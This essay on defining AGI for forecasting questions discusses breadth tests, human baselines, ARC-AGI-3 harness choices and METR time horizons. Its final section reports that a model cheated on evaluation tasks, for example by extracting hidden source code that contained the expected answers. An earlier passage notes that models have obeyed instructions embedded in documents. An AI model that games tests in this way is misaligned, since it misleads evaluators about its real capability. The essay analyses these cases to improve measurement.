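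Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for averages that give lower scores when abilities are uneven. For scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 50, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, is 40. All three belong to a family of formulas in which an exponent sets how heavily weak scores count. The strictest formula in the family takes the minimum, 25. Fourati applied the family to GPT-5, using a slightly different total of 58 percent as the ordinary average. The geometric mean was 16 percent and the harmonic mean was 0. His own measure, which averages across the range from ordinary to harmonic, gave GPT-5 24 percent and GPT-4 7 percent.

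These results show how uneven GPT-5 was, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero with a tiny constant. With a constant a thousand times smaller, the 16 would have been 8. He also points out that 24 percent is near what two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark: about 18 and 10 percent. That could easily be a coincidence, and those puzzles mainly test one of the ten abilities.

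Fourati rejects the plain minimum as a gauge of progress because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. This matters much less for a forecasting question, which only has to resolve yes or no. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a suitable rule, which takes a system's worst result within each family of tests, such as reasoning or tool use, and requires every family to clear a threshold. A question writer could also combine a floor with an average, such as at least 80 percent in each ability and 95 percent overall. Metaculus's general question once did this with MMLU. The drawback is that a floor makes the resolution depend on the worst test as well as on the system's worst ability, as MMLU's faulty answer keys show.

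### What "every" demands

Under LEAP's definition, a system that fails in any one occupation fails the whole test. Suppose there are 200 primarily non-physical occupations and a system has a 99 percent chance of passing in each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing in all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have an even chance, it would need about a 99.65 percent chance in each.

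Relaxing the requirement slightly makes the system much more likely to pass. If the definition required 198 of the 200 occupations, the same system would pass about 68 percent of the time, and if it required 190, the system would almost certainly pass. The result also depends on how finely the definition divides occupations. If each of the 200 were split into two, and the 400 were again independent, the chance of passing them all would drop to about 1.8 percent, although the system and the work would be the same.

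A system's results in different occupations are correlated. One that can't keep track of a long project would fail as an architect, an auditor and a film editor for the same reason, and might start passing in all three once developers fixed that weakness. If the chance of passing in each occupation is still 99 percent, this correlation raises the chance of passing in all of them above 13 percent. The chance would reach 99 percent if a system always passed in either all of them or none. The calculation therefore shows how strict a definition can become when it requires success in "every" occupation, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast.

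Results by profession suggest that the last few occupations could take a while. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored roughly 55 to 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50 to 55 percent in business and law, and below 25 percent in education. This is probably partly because developers give their models far more practice at tasks close to coding than at specialised professional work. If so, more training on the neglected professions could narrow the gap quickly. These benchmark scores don't show where the models would rank among teachers or lawyers.

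Within an occupation, LEAP's rule is more lenient, because the system may fall short on a tenth of the tasks, which could include the most important ones. Emergencies are a small part of an air-traffic controller's work, so a system that handled routine flights very well but emergencies badly might pass in that occupation, even though it would be too unsafe to employ.

In a footnote to the same post, Forecasting Research also describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the standard of comparison from the 90th-percentile professional to the best human, but it no longer requires the system to pass in every occupation. A system that beat 95 percent of professionals in every occupation, but never the best, would therefore meet only the main definition, while one that beat everyone at nearly all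 tasks but was a mediocre tax adviser would meet only the footnote's. The footnote may just be a careless summary, and the survey question used the longer definition, but a reader who sees only the footnote will misunderstand which event the panel was forecasting.

### Median adult, expert or best human

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would measure its written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes sense because most adults can't translate a Portuguese contract, so outperforming them would show very little. But the result still depends on who counts as having the skill. A system that prepares tax returns might beat 90 percent of the people who do their own but only 20 percent of accountants. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, gives the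 Levels high marks for making generality explicit but only partial marks on this point, because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully.

In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing AI systems with a fixed group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Both would take the same tests, covering ten faculties that include attention, learning and social cognition. A system's result would be a profile showing what share of the sample it beats in each faculty. They describe one hypothetical system above the median in all ten, and a stronger one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

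Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in 11. Even then, a system that matched the "median human" in every faculty would outscore about nine people in ten in at least one faculty.

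The same effect is far stronger across occupations. Nobody is in the top tenth of lawyers, actuaries, translators and software engineers at once, let alone of 200 professions. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this kind of standard, writing that they are not measuring a superhuman aggregate of everything educated people know. LEAP's definition requires such an aggregate, so a system that met it would resemble a large firm of first-rate specialists more than one capable colleague.

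The strictest comparison is with the best human alive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people. That would be very hard to verify, because the best person at a task may never take the test. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the highest score in their sample, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 people, ten are in the top 1 percent, but the maximum depends on one person's score.

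People also get better at their jobs when they use AI, so the human standard would rise as the technology improves. LEAP's definition prevents this by fixing the standard at 2025 performance. But many professionals were already using AI tools in 2025, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count the help of those tools. Burnell and colleagues would give the people and the AI systems the same tools. Morris and colleagues would let the answer depend on the task. For example, they suggest judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

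### Leaving out physical work

None of the three definitions requires a robot. Morris and colleagues treat physical ability as something that adds to a system's generality but isn't needed for AGI, though they allow that a system might have to act in the physical world to learn some of what it needs to know. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or motors, so they omit motor skills and touch, although sight and hearing account for 20 of their 100 points.

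Other researchers include physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds its own generality score from the same psychological theory but keeps a domain for sensing and movement, on the grounds that having a body is central to human thinking. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot under their faculty of "generation". Which choice is right depends on what the forecast is for. Someone planning for office work can ignore robots, but someone who wants to know when machines could run a war economy, which was Gubrud's concern in 1997, has to consider them.

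LEAP's definition also depends on which occupations count as "primarily non-physical". The term clearly includes actuaries and excludes roofers, but primary-school teachers are harder to classify. They mostly talk, listen and plan, but they do so while moving around a room and separating children who are fighting. If teaching counts, a system has to beat the 90th-percentile teacher at the non-physical part of the job. Because a system has to meet this standard in every occupation that counts, the decision about teachers alone could move the date when a system meets the definition by years.

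### Human tests as a measure of machines

Psychologists validated their tests on people, so it isn't clear that they measure the same abilities in a machine. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably reasons well too, because the two abilities tend to go together in humans, but a simple program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. GPT-5's profile also departs from the human pattern, with full marks for calculus and none for recalling yesterday's conversation. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychometric tests may be invalid for computers and that someone should check this before including them in an AGI benchmark.

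Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that they test each narrow ability directly instead of inferring one from another, so a system gets no credit for reasoning just because it can reverse digits. This deals with the digit problem, but the list of abilities might still be wrong for machines. IQ tests have no reason to measure abilities that every healthy adult has. For example, a person who finds "ignore your employer and send me the file" in the middle of a contract will not obey it, so no IQ test checks for this. Language models have sometimes followed such instructions. A machine could therefore score 100 and still lack an ability that nobody thought to test in people.

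Developers may also train a system on the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or asking similar new ones, which should catch a system that has memorised answers. This would not satisfy the AI researcher François Chollet. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. A model trained on 100,000 puzzles of one type is also prepared for rephrased versions of them. Burnell and colleagues would make it harder to train for the tests by keeping them private and having an independent third party audit both the tests and the results.

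A fixed set of test questions also tends to cover its subject poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define AGI by descriptions of tasks and treat existing datasets as usually necessary but not sufficient. Testers can use the best tests available at the time, which keeps the definition from becoming outdated. They accept that graders will have to use judgement and may reach different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a given grader was reasonable. This is awkward for a forecasting question with a threshold of 95 points, because one grader might award 94 and another 96.

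Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. The objection is strongest at the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100 points represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would fall short of 100, perhaps on music or calculus, so a system that matched them perfectly would not count as AGI under the definition. A question writer could fix this by testing a few hundred graduates and using their scores to set the threshold.

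The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that searching the web to make up for unreliable recall hides a weakness in the system, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that a history test with web access measures search and not memory. The second approach seems better for a forecast about work, because a client doesn't care whether a lawyer remembered the right statute or looked it up.

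Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A system could reach 100 on the ability score and still fall far short of LEAP's definition, because a well-educated adult's general knowledge is not enough to audit a bank.

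## Adaptation: learning a new task without retraining

A breadth test measures what a system can already do. A new employee also has to learn things she wasn't taught in school, such as the firm's in-house inventory program or a tax rule that took effect last week. Definitions of AGI usually cover this with a phrase like "can learn new tasks from a few examples without retraining". A resolver can't apply that phrase until the question defines "few", "new" and "without retraining".

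"Few" needs a unit and a limit. The limit could be set in worked examples, moves in a game or hours of practice, but people and models use these up at very different rates. In the hour a person might take to read a chapter of a manual and try a few screens, a developer could run a thousand copies of a model, each practising separately. Metaculus's 100-hour cap on Montezuma's Revenge practice deals with this if every copy's play counts towards the total.

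Calling a task "new" requires evidence that the model did not practise it, or something very close to it, during training. Outsiders can rarely check this, as with Metaculus's old limit on the number of SAT papers in a model's training data.

"Without retraining" is the hardest of the three to apply, although it sounds the clearest. Fine-tuning a model on the inventory program changes its weights and clearly breaks the rule. But the system might also improve because it saved notes from an earlier attempt, because it can retrieve stored documents, or because an engineer rewrote its harness around the program. None of these changes the weights, and in the last case the engineer did most of the adapting.

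### Learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from text alone, which researchers call in-context learning. Brown and colleagues made it famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They wrote solved problems into the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, added an unsolved one and let the model continue the text. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64 percent right with no examples and 71 percent with a prompt full of them. When they gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, it could use the word in a sensible sentence.

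These tests did not change GPT-3's weights. The examples affected only the model's calculations on that prompt, so nothing about the invented word carried over to the next conversation. Training on the examples would have made a lasting change to the weights, but training usually takes far more examples.

Brown and colleagues admitted that they couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had learned in training. Five English sentences with French translations are too few to teach a model French, but they can show a model already trained on French that the user wants a translation.

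Tanzer and colleagues designed a cleaner test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They gave models a linguist's grammar book and some supporting material for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, on a 100-point scale of overlap with correct translations, while a person who had studied the same material scored 51.6. This test comes close to what a forecaster needs because the task was very probably new to the models, the learning material was fixed, and a human had learned from it too.

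Even so, the models may not have learned in the way the title suggests. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. Both studies used models that are now old, but question writers who want a clause to test learning from instructions still shouldn't include hundreds of solved examples in the materials.

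### Skill per unit of practice

Because developers can buy skill with training data, François Chollet put the amount of practice into the definition of intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

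Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from what the system practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game and each wins 80 percent of its matches, so both have a skill of 0.8. For both, generalisation difficulty is 0.5, priors are 1, and every ten practice games count as one unit of experience. The first system practised for 10 games and scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 1), or 0.2. The second practised for 990 games and scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 99), or 0.004. Chollet's measure rates the first system 50 times higher, although an ordinary skill test would rate them equal. A third system that never practised, but whose programmer wrote in the winning strategy, would also score very low because its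 priors would be huge.

Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real system, because Chollet measured its terms by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general method exists for finding that length. It is also unclear how the formula should treat prior experience, since a language model's training may have included every published book on card games, and people also bring decades of experience to a new game. Chollet's practical answer was to build tests that rely only on knowledge everyone acquires in early childhood, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

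His first such test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule changes with every puzzle. In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI series and tests commercial models on it. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

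### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a new game

The foundation's latest test replaces the puzzles with small video games. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The agent is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not how the controls work, what the rules are or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. They are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

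The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on its first encounter with a game. For each level, the scorers divide the typical human's number of actions by the agent's and square the result. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25 percent for that level. To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4 percent.

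Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. An agent that matches the human on the first four levels but needs twice as many actions on the fifth scores 75 percent on the game. An agent that completes only the first three levels can score at most 40 percent, however efficiently it plays.

Counting actions is a sensible way to limit practice, because an agent can't try thousands of random moves and still score well. But the score doesn't account for computation between moves, when the agent may reason for as long as its developer is willing to pay for.

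The human comparison is also more demanding than it sounds. The foundation states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level is the median among only those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score about 48 percent. A question that requires "human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore require a score of either about 48 or 100 percent.

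### From 0.5 percent to saturation

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1 percent. The spring models did little better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, as revised in April | Minimal interface |
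| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten, which brought the total to six of 25 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Six weeks later, Astra's better run was almost perfect.

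ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both Astra scores, which are for the same model and the same hidden games. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. The model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies, and it must decide what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the earlier parts of the conversation when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

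OpenAI had argued for such features in July. The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest parts of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI compares this to figuring out the game anew each turn. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize began reporting both conditions.

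Memory between moves seems to have mattered more for Astra than the amount of thinking per move. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 percentage points above its best result in the Standard harness. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but it now accepts that Astra has surpassed people on this measure.

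OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the model "saturates" the benchmark and reported only the 99.9 score. Many people then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The Next Web did so in its launch coverage, as it concedes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like change is from 7.8 to 62.7, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The table doesn't show which harness was used, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 percent, so the other near-perfect scores are probably Provider Adapter results too. Inkling 2 Small, a recent model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3,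 so scores on the older static puzzles are a poor guide to performance in the games.

### Choosing between the harnesses

A question written in March 2026 might have asked whether any AI system would score at least 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. It would have resolved as "yes" in September if the Provider Adapter harness counted, but Astra's Standard score would have left it open. The writer could hardly have named either one in March, because the paper described a plan to report official scores without any harness.

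The Standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a prompt change that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The change probably makes little difference to the overall trend, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5 percent with the new prompt, but a forecasting question should still name a version of the harness or say that later versions count.

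ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That harness is the right choice for comparing models or measuring how well a model chooses what to write down. The Provider Adapter condition seems better for a question about AGI, because a company that hires an AI bookkeeper gets the developer's product with its memory features switched on. Human bookkeepers also keep their thoughts from one step to the next when their work is judged.

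The more important distinction is between a general harness and one built for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment in which researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied the strategy for the first game, and that strategy didn't transfer. The Provider Adapter gains look very different because they extend across 55 hidden games and every level of reasoning effort.

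A forecasting question also needs a cost limit and a rule about repeated attempts. ARC Prize published 12 Astra runs, one at each of six effort levels in each of two harnesses. Each run cost more than $17,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy caps runs at $10,000. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but cost about 20 times as much, so a definition of AGI with a strict cost limit could exclude the run that provides the strongest evidence of adaptation.

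### Evidence that a task is new

ARC Prize tries to keep its games new by hiding all but 25 of them. Another 55 are semi-private, which means ARC Prize sends them to companies' models under agreements that the companies won't retain the data. It keeps a further 55 under tighter control for its competition. It admits that some semi-private material could leak over time.

Hiding the games doesn't prevent a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may be new in its details but close to something the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain integers.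 In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code, though the prompt didn't mention the code or the benchmark.

That shows the model had seen ARC material, but not how much the material helped. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives stronger evidence that specialised training can produce high scores. The company trained a tiny model from scratch on only ARC data, in about four hours on one chip, and reports that it solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. The same approach scored about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A model like this has no general intelligence, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 can't establish that a system has general intelligence.

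For ARC-AGI-3, the designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a good test of variety within the benchmark, but it can't show whether a company has built 10,000 games of its own in the same format since March. No published result shows how much of the rise to 99.9 percent came from training on such games.

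Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden games can help show whether it trained on the public ones, since that training should raise its public score. The comparison only works if we know which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones. The public games could be easier, as the paper says, but some overfitting to them could also explain the gap.

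A question writer can get better evidence by having an independent group write the tasks after the model's training has ended, in a format that no earlier benchmark uses. Tasks based on a firm's private software or an unpublished board game would work well. This approach is expensive because each task can be used for only one round of tests.

### Learning that lasts

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about 20 minutes at most, and the agent can forget all of it afterwards. An employee has to remember what she learned months earlier, and should get faster at a job with practice. Continual learning means learning one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones.

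Updating a model's weights after every task is the obvious way to adapt it, but new training tends to overwrite old abilities. Wang and colleagues measured this in *TRACE* (2023), a benchmark that trains a model on eight datasets in succession. One version of Meta's Llama 2 solved 28.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before this training and 2 percent after it. The model was small by current standards, and the training included no special protection against forgetting, so the result is weak evidence of how much today's systems would forget.

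Most commercial products keep an external memory of past conversations instead of updating the model's weights. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) tests such memories with 500 questions about long chat histories. Some questions require the assistant to combine facts from several conversations, others to detect that a user's circumstances have changed, and others to decline to answer because the history doesn't contain the information. Accuracy fell by about 30 percent for commercial assistants and models given long prompts when the information was spread over a long history.

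Remembering facts about a user is different from improving at a job. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, fed information to agents piece by piece and tested whether they could find a stored fact, learn a new skill from the conversation, understand a long history as a whole, and replace outdated facts. None of the methods they tried mastered all four. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. All these results predate the models that saturated ARC-AGI-3, so the test designs are more useful to a question writer than the results.

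### Whether prompt, memory and tools are enough

Some researchers think a language model mostly retrieves stored skills, however general it looks. *ARC-AGI-3*, written when the best score on its benchmark was below 1 percent, argued that reasoning models work well only on subjects that their training covered and where a program could check their answers during training. On this view, more training adds skills without making the system better at acquiring them, and its developers have to adapt it to each new field.

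Kriuk (2026) argues more broadly, in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, that the human "has been moved, not removed", because someone has to choose the prompt, the fine-tuning data and the documents to retrieve. He adds that a large language model can't change its own structure, even when a decision tree (a simple flowchart of yes-or-no tests) would suit the problem.

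The other camp judges a system by whether it can do the new task, wherever the learning is stored. OpenAI points to a video of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is only moderate evidence of adaptation, since the first Slay the Spire has years of strategy guides online. Astra's behaviour in the ARC games is better evidence. It invented a compact notation to track objects and plan moves. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. This also answers Kriuk's point about structure, because a model that can write and run a decision tree doesn't need to have that structure itself.

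Astra's score is strong evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. Training on similar games may explain some of the score, but no one gave Astra the rules of the hidden games. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which real work often lacks. Whether notes can replace lasting learning over months remains in dispute. They probably can for work that people already do from manuals and records, but they seem less likely to be enough for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail.

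A forecasting question doesn't have to settle whether changing a system's weights counts as retraining if it restricts human help instead. A ban on changing weights would exclude a system that trained itself overnight on its own day's work, which is arguably the closest thing to how people learn. It would also exclude the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 using test-time training, in which a program automatically adjusts the model's weights while it works on the test puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated optimisation for each puzzle as the defining theme of that year's contest.

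A similar rule should cover where a system's saved notes came from. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini's weights didn't change, but GPT-5.6 had already explored the games. Chollet's measure divides skill gained by prior knowledge and experience, so that exploration belongs in the denominator.

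| What helps the system with the new task | Suggested ruling |
|---|---|
| A manual or examples that a new employee would also get | Allow, within the stated budget |
| Notes from its own practice | Allow, and count the practice |
| Notes from another system's practice | Exclude, or count that practice too |
| Retrieval from a store of documents | Allow if nobody added solutions to the task |
| Memory features that the developer supplies for every task | Allow |
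| A harness that engineers built or changed for the task | Exclude |
| Fine-tuning that the developer's staff set up for the task | Exclude |
| Automatic updates to its own weights from its own practice | Allow, and count the practice |

A clause based on these rulings might require testers to give a system the manual for unpublished office software and eight hours of practice, counted across all its copies. The system would then have to do a set of jobs as accurately as the median of 20 office workers with the same manual and practice time. After the system had spent a month on other work, the testers would set similar jobs without giving it the manual again, though it could consult anything it had saved. A system that learns only within one conversation could pass the first test but would fail the second.

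## Long-horizon autonomy: how long a system can work unaided

A bookkeeper who learns a firm's accounting software in a morning may spend the next week using it to close the annual accounts. She has to remember why she made each adjustment, and an error in Monday's figures might not show up until Thursday. METR's definition of AGI includes projects that last for months, and other definitions require "multi-day" work. The best-known measure of a system's ability to do long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

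### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking the shell script out of four files takes a person about three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

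The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable time.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the logarithm of the task's length, $t$:

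$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50 percent horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t$ equals $h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon at any success rate:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

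Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 0.7. Its odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. For an eight-hour task, the odds are (12/8)^0.7, or 1.33 to 1, which is a 57 percent chance. For a 40-hour task, the chance is 30 percent. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the model's 80 percent horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.7), or about 1 hour 40 minutes.

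The logarithm treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came from models moving through this easier range.

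### From minutes to two working days

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high.

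The Mythos result has a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one to seven working days. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If a model passes nearly every task, its horizon is long, but the suite has too few long tasks to measure it precisely.

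METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

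### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different horizons from the same set of runs. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

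| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

A forecasting question that required a 50 percent horizon of at least 40 hours would resolve "no" under the standard rule and "yes" under either of the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

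The standard rule makes the most sense for a definition of AGI, because an employer who asks for a payroll program gains nothing from one that passes the tests but can't pay anyone. However, the rule can underrate a model that cheated on a task it could have done honestly.

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated probably overstates its ability, because it gains more from cheating on tasks it can't otherwise solve. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR thinks the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A forecasting question should therefore fix the instructions as well as the scoring rule, and it could let testers repeat a task after removing the shortcut.

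### What "multi-day" leaves open

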